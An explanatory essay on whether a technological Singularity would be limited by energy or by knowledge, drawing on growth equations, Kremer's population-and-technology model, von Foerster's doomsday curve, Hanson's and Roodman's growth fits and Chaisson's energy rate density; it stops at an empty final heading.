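# Is the Singularity limited by energy or by knowledge?

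## What would it mean for the Singularity to be limited by energy or by knowledge?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology or intelligence grows so fast that the earlier pattern of growth breaks down. In most versions of the idea, better technology, especially smarter machines, would speed up the development of still better technology. People who take the idea seriously disagree about what would set the pace of this feedback and what would eventually stop it. Some point to physical inputs (energy, raw materials, factories and machines), and others point to knowledge (the ideas and designs that make those inputs useful).

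The term "Singularity" goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann talked about progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism based on a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His abstract already touches on both limits. People would first have to understand more about the brain or about thought, and the machine would probably need "vast artificial neural circuitry".

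In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good and gave the event its present name. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" and considered superhuman intelligence its essence. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

People have since come to use the term much more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports the view of an industry analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because AI systems do not yet set their own goals or sustain themselves, criteria that have little to do with how fast anything grows.

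### Nine meanings

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature. He returned to the list in *Energy requirements of the singularity* to ask how much energy each would take. The table shows each meaning beside his answer.

| Meaning | What it claims | About growth? | Energy it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Yes | More, unless efficiency rises faster still |
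| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Yes | Unclear |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes | Unclear |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than humans come into existence | Not necessarily | Unclear |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can predict the future from present knowledge | No | No requirement |
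| Phase transition | Society or intelligence shifts to a new form of organisation | No | Perhaps a fixed amount, perhaps none in particular |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Yes | Rapidly more; shortages cause the crises |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Partly | May coincide with a peak in energy use, but need not |
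| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Yes, though few believe it | Physics forbids it |

Superintelligence does not necessarily involve acceleration. Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises in a straight line from a very low start. People notice little for a long time, then machine ability passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising.

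Asking whether energy or knowledge limits the Singularity makes sense only for the meanings that involve growth. The prediction horizon does not require growth, because it describes how far ahead people can see, and a failure of foresight uses no energy. In one model in Sandberg's survey, buyers and sellers repeatedly adjust prices and quantities to each other. For some supply and demand curves, the sequence becomes chaotic, so a tiny error about today's price grows exponentially and forecasts soon become worthless, even if the market stays the same size.

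### Three kinds of growth, and a fourth that levels off

One short equation covers most of the growth models:

x' = g·x^φ

In the equation x' = g·x^φ, x is the level of technology or knowledge, x' is the speed at which it rises, and g is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly the present level feeds further growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g·x^(φ−1). The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls φ − 1 an elasticity of growth to level, meaning that a 1% higher level goes with a growth rate about φ − 1 percent higher.

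The difference is easy to see in doubling times. If x starts at 1 and g is 0.03, growth begins at 3% a year.

- At φ = 0.5, the first doubling takes 28 years and the second 39. Growth continues but falls further and further behind an exponential.
- At φ = 1, every doubling takes 23 years. This is exponential growth.
- At φ = 2, the first doubling takes 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years, and x reaches infinity at the end of them.

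Mathematicians call that last outcome a finite-time singularity. For any φ above 1, it arrives at time x₀^(1−φ) / (g(φ−1)), where x₀ is the starting level (*Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, 2016). A φ of 1.01 is enough, which is why Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, concluded that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth.

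Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model must take over before the date when the model reaches infinity. Sandberg compares such models to Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity, which also contain singularities but work well away from them. A model can therefore describe decades of real growth well and still be wrong about how the growth ends.

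Ord also shows that the equation leaves out a kind of growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. This happens when x' is proportional to x·log(x). So evidence of faster-than-exponential growth would not by itself establish that a finite-time singularity lies ahead, even in theory.

The simplest way to build in an end is the logistic curve:

x' = g·x·(1 − x/K)

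K is the level at which growth stops. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. x increases most per year when it reaches half of K, the inflexion point in Sandberg's list. After that the curve flattens out towards K. Sandberg interprets K as the total of what there is to know, supposing that the universe holds only so many useful facts and that the remaining ones get harder to find. K could equally be the size of an energy supply. The equation is the same in both cases, and the early part of the curve shows little sign of the limit, since x still grows at 99% of its unhindered rate when it is one hundredth of K.

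### Testing which limit binds

Suppose that the supply of energy, materials and machines rose by 10% overnight while knowledge stayed as it was. Now suppose instead that knowledge rose by 10% and the physical inputs stayed as they were. The binding limit is the one whose increase would move progress more. Economists express the response as an output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Progress is energy-limited when the physical inputs have the larger elasticity, and knowledge-limited when knowledge does. ("Energy" is shorthand here for the whole physical side, machines included.)

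The result of this test depends on how we measure knowledge, which has no natural unit. Growth economists often measure it by the extra output that people get from the same labour and machines. On that measure, 10% more knowledge means 10% more output by definition, so knowledge will nearly always have the larger effect. If we instead count designs, or the research effort behind them, either energy or knowledge could have the larger effect. The test also doesn't account for how hard each increase is to achieve. A 10% rise in electricity supply might do more for progress than a 10% improvement in algorithms and still be the worse choice, if the power stations take five years and the algorithms take one.

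The distinction between a rate limit and a ceiling matters at least as much. A rate limit sets how fast progress goes now, while a ceiling sets how far it can eventually go. In the logistic equation, g sets the pace and K sets the final level, and changing one doesn't change the other.

Ord's paper contains a good example of a rate limit, the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to help build its successor. If the generation time is fixed, no finite gain per generation, however large, can take the process to infinity by a finite date. The generation time has to shrink towards zero. Suppose each new generation needs a new chip factory. Construction then limits the rate of progress, even if the ceiling is far higher because there is enough silicon and sunlight for a million more factories.

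Energy could limit how fast a Singularity proceeds while knowledge limits how far it goes, or the reverse. Sandberg notes that growth in anything physical must eventually slow, since even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time. He thinks it is much less obvious that knowledge has an upper limit or that resources strongly constrain it.

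### A chip belongs on both sides

Computer hardware is hard to classify because it depends on both energy and knowledge. Each chip takes materials, energy and factory time to make, and electricity to run. It also embodies a design that took years of engineering but costs almost nothing to copy as a file. Gains in chip efficiency show how much the design matters. Koomey's law, a historical trend that Sandberg cites, put the doubling time for computations per joule at about 1.57 years. A decade at that pace would give some 80 times as much computation from the same electricity.

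In Vinge's scenario for how the Singularity might fail to happen, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because people cannot automate the increasingly complex design work. The world has some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. From outside, this would look like a hardware limit, but the cause would be the failure to automate design.

A workable rule is to treat more chips of an existing design as physical input, and more computation from the same silicon and electricity as knowledge. The rule will not settle every case, because engineers often need a new kind of factory before they can make a better chip.

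### When only one input grows

If knowledge grows rapidly while energy stays fixed, the effect on output depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Higher values mean easier replacement.

Take an economy with two inputs of equal weight, knowledge A and energy E, both starting at 1. The standard formula for output is

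Y = (½·A^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

with the smaller of the two inputs as the limiting case at σ = 0, and the square root of their product at σ = 1. Output starts at 1. Then knowledge rises tenfold and energy does not rise at all.

| σ | Output after the tenfold rise | Output if knowledge rises for ever | Effect of a further 1% of energy | Effect of a further 1% of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
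| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | Approaches 2 | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 3.2 | No upper limit | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | No upper limit | 0.24% | 0.76% |

In the row for σ = 0.5, multiplying knowledge by ten less than doubles output, and no further increase in knowledge would double it. Before the increase, the two inputs mattered equally. Afterwards, an extra 1% of energy raises output ten times as much as an extra 1% of knowledge, so the increase in knowledge has turned a balanced economy into an energy-limited one. At σ = 2, the same increase makes knowledge the more valuable input, and growth can continue with energy fixed.

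A good part of the dispute therefore depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and σ probably changes with the time allowed. A data centre can't run without power today, whatever its engineers know, but within ten years they may find a way to do the same work with a tenth of the electricity.

### The case for each

In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman what one thing he would want more of in order to have more compute, the computing power that builds and runs AI systems. Altman replied, "Electrons" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He makes a longer argument in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he expects machines to take over the building of data centres and the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity as a result. On this view, automation removes the other bottlenecks one after another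 until energy is the remaining limit.

Stiefel and Coggan argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that present semiconductor technology is orders of magnitude too inefficient, and that its energy demands are a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" to general intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

The comparison with the brain can also support the view that knowledge is the limit. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. If evolution found a design that thinks on so little power, then the obstacle is that nobody knows how to build an equivalent. Sandberg (2016) argues in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that the energy needs of newly designed AI may bear little relation to the brain's, because such a system could work directly with high-level representations and skip the billions of nerve impulses that produce them in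 a person. Altman told Cowen he was sure that people could make incredibly smart models with much less compute, but he expects that they would then want more of those models.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby made an older argument for knowledge in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). Any random process will produce right answers if it runs long enough. By Ashby's reckoning, the colliding molecules in one cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, spell out a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they spell out wrong equations just as readily. Producing candidates is therefore easy, and intelligence consists in selecting the right one.

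But selection can take work, and how much it takes determines whether energy or knowledge is the limit. Sandberg leaves the amount open. He writes that superintelligence needs modest energy if it is a matter of "smart insights", but a lot if it takes an enormous computational search through masses of data. Ashby's machine, the Homeostat, searched for a stable state by trying settings from a random stock of about 300,000 combinations. Every trial uses some energy, so an insight that rules out half the candidates in advance saves about half the energy.

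## What does the long record of population and output suggest?

For nearly all of history, people did the searching for better designs, and they needed land to feed them. Estimates of population and output are therefore our longest record of knowledge and physical inputs working together. Figures used by the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) put the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 6 billion at the end of the twentieth century. The growth rate rose as the population grew, and if that pattern continued for long enough, it could end in a finite-time singularity.

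### The doomsday equation

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, gave a date for the singularity in a *Science* article titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They searched the literature for estimates of world population, found 24 covering the period from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to be copies of others.

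Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as in the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they communicate and can act together against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster than a small one. They fitted this curve to the estimates:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The best fit was N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where N is the population and t is the year. On this curve, the population becomes infinite in mid-November 2026. The population estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is nearly a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

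The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks that they never believed in the catastrophe and expected some form of control to hold population down. Their article does propose one, a "peoplo-stat" that would cut births to about half their level at the time.

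The table compares their curve with the population that followed. The economist Michael Kremer collected the figures up to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the figure for 1998 is DeLong's. The United Nations estimate for 2025 appears in Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026).

| Year | Curve (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
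| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1998 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. Stuart Umpleby, who followed it for decades, titled his 1987 update *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994. Sandberg dates the failure to 1970, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts it at around 2000. The dates differ because the growth rate fell below the curve's rate before population fell below the curve. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s, while the curve called for 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4%. Fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put population so far ahead that the curve did not catch up until the 1990s.

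By mid-2025 the hyperbolic curve required population to grow by 72% a year. No human population can grow that fast, whatever its food supply, so the curve had to stop matching the actual population before 2026, even if nobody had chosen to have fewer children.

### Land, people and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues found a curve that fit the population record well, but they had only a loose idea of what caused the pattern. Kremer derived the same curve from three economic assumptions: the amount of land is fixed, the population grows until people live at subsistence, and every person is equally likely to invent something.

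Start with output. Kremer's equation is

Y = A·L^α·T^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the population and T is land. The exponents are output elasticities. Kremer considers one third a generous figure for land's exponent, which leaves two thirds for labour.

Land does not grow, so we can set T to 1. Dividing by L gives income per person:

y = A·L^(α−1)

Because α is below 1, income per person falls as the population rises. More people on the same fields produce more food in total but less per person.

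The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. If income is above some subsistence level ȳ, population grows, and if income is below it, population shrinks. Income therefore keeps returning to ȳ. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for the population gives

L = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If land's exponent is one third, the power 1/(1−α) is 3, so doubling technology lets the same land support eight times as many people, none of them richer than before. According to Ashraf and Galor (2011) in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory is that better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to a larger population.

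The third assumption is about where technology comes from. A field can feed only so many people, but any number of people can use the same idea. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, then twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

A'/A = g·L

where g is research productivity per person. From the previous step, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together,

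L'/L = [g/(1−α)]·L, or L' = k·L², with k = g/(1−α)

This is the growth equation x' = g·x^φ with φ = 2. (The k here is not von Foerster's exponent.) The equation's solution is a hyperbola, L = 1/(k·(t₀ − t)). Its exponent of 1 is almost exactly the value von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting.

Land is the physical limit in this model. In a farming economy it also supplied most of the energy, since food, fodder and firewood all grew on it. If inventions stop, population levels off at the number the land can feed. Inventions raise that number, and the larger population then produces inventions faster.

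In Kremer's model, 10% more land leads in the long run to 10% more people and 10% faster technological growth, while 10% more technology leads to 33% more people and 33% faster growth. By the test for a binding limit, the economy is therefore knowledge-limited, though this result depends on how Kremer measures technology, and land also affects the pace of discovery. The model also assumes that technology can make up for missing land without limit, because the elasticity of substitution in an equation of this form is always 1. Kremer notes that he left out exhaustible resources and any final limit on technology, and that if the model included them, population growth could make people poorer in the long run.

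Kremer checked the prediction against 37 periods covering a million years. On average, population grew about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people. When he estimated the power of L in the growth rate from the data, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, compared with 1 in the simple model.

### Five regions that lost touch

Correlations over time are weak evidence, because almost everything about human society has grown. Kremer therefore looked for places that began alike and then developed separately. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several regions. People on either side had almost no contact until European ships arrived. If the number of new ideas is proportional to the number of people, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

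| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, and the Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and archaeologists have found that they once made bone tools but lost the skill. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if size had nothing to do with technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions still inhabited and 1 in 120 for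 all five.

There are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. Roodman mentions Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's north–south shape slowed the spread of innovations across its climates, so a landmass's layout may matter as well as its area. The model also fits the regions' densities less well than their ranking. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of his estimate of the actual density. This also required a value of k about six times the one from his population regression. He suggests several possible reasons, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BC is too low.

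Even so, this is better evidence on cause and effect than any curve fitted to world totals, because flooding, not invention, determined the amount of land. More land came first, then more people, then more knowledge, so a physical input can evidently set the pace at which knowledge grows. Britain, by contrast, advanced through imported knowledge on the same land. It had fallen behind after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC, and then immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

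### A smooth curve or a series of steps?

In Kremer's model, growth is always accelerating. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that the economy usually grows at a steady rate but on rare occasions switches to a much faster one. He fitted this model to 54 estimates of total world output from two million BC onwards and found three growth modes.

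| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

In Hanson's model, 6.3 years is the doubling time of only the newest part of the economy, which was still mixed with the older part. World output as a whole was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. The model's average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Some of that advantage comes from the model having eight adjustable numbers (three starting levels, three growth rates and two that describe how sharp the transitions are), while a hyperbola has two or three.

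Kremer's own population figures give some support to the steps. Population rose from 7 million in 4000 BC to 200 million in AD 600, so under Kremer's equation the growth rate should have risen almost thirtyfold. Instead, it was 0.07% a year at the start and 0.05% at the end, with a faster spell between 1000 and 200 BC. On average, population doubled every 950 years, very near the rate of Hanson's farming mode. Kremer attributes later periods of weak growth to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and argues that the growth rate clearly rises over long enough periods, averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600.

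The two readings differ on what holds progress back. In Kremer's model, any addition to population or technology speeds things up a little. In Hanson's, ordinary additions make the economy larger without making it grow faster, and acceleration has to wait for a new mode. He suggests that a mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, a condition that could be physical or intellectual. For the industrial mode he leans, weakly, towards a new way of creating and spreading knowledge, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the whole economy grew that fast. (What started the Industrial Revolution is a dispute of its own.)

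Hanson also estimated that if another step were as large as the earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks. One of his methods puts the change at 2067 or 2075, and another at 1976 or 1996, dates that have passed without it. With only three growth modes to compare, there is little to extrapolate from.

### Roodman's explosion date

Roodman returned to smooth acceleration with better statistics. Earlier authors had mostly drawn a curve and measured how far the data lay from it. He treated history as one run of a process that could have gone otherwise, in which a plague or a change of climate might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years. Informally, his equation is

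growth rate of output = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

The first term represents the part of their output that societies reinvest in people, machines and technology. The second, δ, accounts for decay. B is the elasticity of growth with respect to level, which equals φ − 1 in the growth equation.

Roodman estimated B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05) for world output since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output therefore raises the reinvestment part of the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, an eventual explosion is all but certain in his model, with a median year of 2047 and a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data gave medians from 2041 to 2060. When he used population alone, the median was 2175, with a standard error of almost 48 years.

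Those error ranges reflect uncertainty about the numbers in the equation but assume that the equation still applies. Roodman found signs that it doesn't. Growth was faster than his model predicted during the nineteenth century, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the predictions. When he stopped the same data series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data delayed it by sixteen years, to 2047.

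Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse.

### Why the acceleration stopped

*End of the world in 2026?* argues that von Foerster's curve went wrong because it ignored resource limits, since a finite world can support only so many people. The evidence from the period doesn't fit this explanation. If food or land had run short, incomes would have fallen towards subsistence and more people would have died. Instead, incomes rose and women had fewer children. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports that the UN now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline.

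Demographers call this change the demographic transition, and Kremer showed that a fuller version of his model can produce it. In the simple version, population adjusts instantly to the food supply, but real populations take time to grow. While inventions came slowly, births kept up with them and income stayed near subsistence. As the population grew, inventions came faster, until technology outpaced births and income per person began to climb. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, so the feedback that had sped up population growth eventually slowed it. Economists have suggested several reasons for the fall in births, including that parents' time becomes more valuable and that children need more education.

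A shortage of ideas is harder to dismiss. Technology kept improving after 1970, but income per person in the United States has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820 without speeding up, even as the economy and the number of potential inventors became vastly larger. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, argues that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to research. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, the population must grow steadily just to keep growth steady. Growth can then be faster than exponential only if additional output leads to additional people.

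In an account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman explains that for most of history, new insights about growing wheat or raising sheep led to larger populations, but that this pattern reversed in the last century. A richer world now has higher living standards and smaller families. The immediate shortage was therefore of people, because families chose to have fewer children than the old feedback would have required.

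People, like chips, belong on both sides of the question, because they are physical inputs who need food and about two decades to grow up, and they are also the source of new ideas. Even if fertility had not fallen, the acceleration would have reached a limit, because nobody can shorten a human generation to a year. Sandberg describes a revised hyperbolic model by Sergei Kapitza that removes the singularity by allowing for the limits of human reproduction. Sandberg also concludes that extremely rapid growth would be likely if minds became cheap to copy, as AI systems might. Greater output could then lead to more researchers again, and how fast this happened would depend on how quickly people could supply the machines and electricity to run them.

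### How much of the record is guesswork?

Estimates of the world's population before about 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, for example on how many people a given way of farming could support. A database that climate modellers use puts the uncertainty in its population estimates at 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

Figures for earlier periods are less reliable. Hanson rejected Kremer's numbers for years before 10,000 BC as "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with newer ones, including Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman later multiplied the area and density that Weiss had stated and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the published paper contained an error.

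The sources also depend on one another. Roodman notes that published population series rarely disagree by more than 30%, mainly because researchers copied and adjusted earlier ones. Kremer took most of his population figures from the atlas of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong started from Kremer's figures and estimated early income from the speed of population growth. Hanson used DeLong's output series, and Roodman went back to McEvedy and Jones. For ancient times, "world output" is little more than population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person. Hanson and Roodman therefore didn't test Kremer's pattern on independent data.

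Kremer has reasonable answers to some of this. Random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the relationship he found, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too high. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have thought that population jumped after a great invention and then levelled off, so they probably didn't build a hyperbola into their numbers. Roodman tested his fit by scaling all the ancient figures up or down in line with their uncertainty, and the explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050. Any plausible correction to the figures would still show acceleration.

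The explosion dates obtained by fitting the long record are no basis for a forecast, because they can shift by decades when the exponent changes and can even fall in the past. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit to the population record with doomsday moved to about 2100 and the exponent raised to 1.17. Replacing Roodman's output series with DeLong's, with both ending in 2000, moves the median explosion date from 2031 to 2022.

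### What a fitted curve can reveal about the limit

More accurate figures would not be enough to identify the cause of the growth, because different causes can produce the same curve. Kremer gives an example in which new technology depends only on existing technology, and people play no part in invention. If that dependence is strong enough, with φ at about 4, population follows the same hyperbola as in his own model. He had to use other evidence to choose between the two. With φ at 4, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made it grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened. The separated regions are also evidence against the idea, because if people played no part, technology should have grown as fast in Tasmania as in Eurasia.

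World totals can't show which input mattered more, because population, cultivated land, energy use and knowledge all rose together. The flooding of the land bridges came closest to changing just one of them.

The record is even weaker evidence about the ceiling on growth. Roodman ran a version of his theoretical model in which economic activity depletes natural resources that otherwise slowly renew. Output accelerated as before, then resources plunged and output fell to zero. Rein Taagepera's population model can also switch from hyperbolic growth to decline when resources run out. An observer inside either model would see acceleration for a long time and could easily mistake it for evidence that resources didn't matter.

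The record does support a narrower conclusion, that the limit land set at any one time was not permanent. Since 10,000 BC, knowledge has raised the number of people the Earth feeds about two-thousandfold. The pace of that increase depended on how many people there were to make discoveries. Land restricted that number for most of history, and family size restricts it now. Sandberg calls the usefulness of dating a singularity from historical fits debatable, and suggests watching for feedback loops with increasing returns instead. The loop that drove the hyperbola worked through births, and since about 1970 it has not produced the faster growth that the curve required.

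## Did energy or knowledge drive the great leaps of the past?

Land supplied most of a farming economy's energy, so some scholars have focused on energy rather than land, and argued that societies advance by using more energy.

In the 1940s the American anthropologist Leslie White expressed this view as a formula:

C = E × T

In White's formula, C = E × T, C is the level of a society's cultural development, E is the energy harnessed per person per year, and T is the efficiency of the tools that use it. White is remembered for emphasizing energy, but doubling T raises C just as much as doubling E, and T is a form of knowledge. Because the formula multiplies the two, better tools could make up for any shortage of energy. The formula is hard to test because nobody has a unit for C.

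The sociologist Gerhard Lenski, who built on White's work from the 1960s onwards, thought information was more basic than energy. He argued that what a society knows determines how much energy it can capture, and that the great advances were new ways of passing on information. Genes came first, then learning from experience, then signs, and finally language and writing.

### Watts per kilogram

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) extends the energy view to the whole universe. He finds information too hard to define and measure, and writes that it may help describe some systems but "energy is needed to make and operate them". He instead measures complexity by energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass.

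| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| The most recently evolved plants | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 3 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| World society today | 50 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 200 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Jet airliner | 2,700 |

The Sun comes last because its output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts is spread over 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. The human brain uses 20 watts in less than 1.5 kilograms of tissue, which is about 75,000 times as much power per kilogram. A high value means that energy use is concentrated, but the total can still be very small. A superintelligent machine with a value far above the brain's might still run on the electricity supply of one house.

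When Chaisson plots these values against the age of the systems, they rise faster and faster over 14 billion years, and the values for machines have lately been rising faster than those for human societies. He concludes that a technological singularity is near, but by "singularity" he means a major evolutionary milestone, close to the "phase transition" in Sandberg's list. The formation of stars and the origin of life were earlier milestones, and Chaisson sees no reason to think the next one will be more important. He also notes that the values for any one kind of system often level off after a steep rise, and he doesn't think anyone can predict evolution from such data.

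The ranking depends heavily on which mass Chaisson counts. He counts the whole machine for a car but only people's bodies for society, leaving out their buildings and roads. World society uses about 2,600 watts per person, so adding ten tonnes of structures and machines for each person would cut its value from 50 to about 0.26 watts per kilogram, below that of a plant.

A more serious weakness is that the measure can't register a better design that does the same work with less energy, because power and weight fall together. By Chaisson's figures, a Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s used about 22 kilowatts in each of its several cabinets, and a modern laptop does about as much computing on 60 watts. That is one of the great technical advances of the period, yet the Cray scores 32 watts per kilogram and the laptop 28. Mouse brains, at 10 watts per kilogram, also score nearly as high as human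 ones. Chaisson replies that he is measuring complexity, not intelligence, but intelligence is what matters for a Singularity.

David LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, accepts that complex systems need a flow of energy to maintain themselves and grow. He calls this necessary but not sufficient, since a larger flow does not by itself make anything more complex. Adding wood to a bonfire, for example, increases the flow of energy without making the fire more complex. We would expect the correlation between energy flow and complexity in Chaisson's data whether energy caused complexity or complex systems simply became better at capturing energy.

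### Which came first?

The order of events can help separate cause from effect. In *A rigorous periodization of ‘big’ history*, Robert Aunger (2007) searched the history of the universe for transitions in which a new source of energy led to a new kind of structure, and new means of control then stabilised that structure. He found 16, from the first atoms to nuclear power. For steam, the engine was the energy source, nation states and corporations were the structures, and canals, roads and railways provided the control.

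The gaps between transitions grew longer before life existed but have become shorter on Earth. About a billion years passed between the first cells and complex cells, the next transition. The gap before farming was 20,000 years, the gap before steam 250 years and the gap before nuclear power 20 years.

In Aunger's theory, energy defines and starts each transition, but information explains why the transitions have accelerated. Unlike stars, living things can use genes to pass on what worked to later generations. Animals that learn from each other added a second way to pass on information, and writing and machines added a third. Each addition let new forms build on old ones faster.

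LePoire reverses the order within each transition. In his view, as *On Trends and Periods in Big History* (Aunger, 2024) describes it, new ways of storing and transmitting information come first and make possible the structures that capture more energy, such as those for photosynthesis. Events billions of years ago are too poorly dated to show who is right.

The spacing of the transitions is also weak evidence about a coming Singularity. Aunger thought in 2007 that one was implausible, because the time a transition takes had stopped shrinking about a century earlier. Electricity and the oil engine took about 30 years each and nuclear power 25. He attributed this leveling off to the time people need to change how they live. But his argument rests on three transitions, and the gaps between them were still getting shorter. Other lists would give other patterns, since researchers have counted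 from 8 to 28 major periods and two of the longest lists have almost no entries in common. Historians may also find more turning points in recent centuries because they know more about those centuries.

### Coal, wages and useful knowledge

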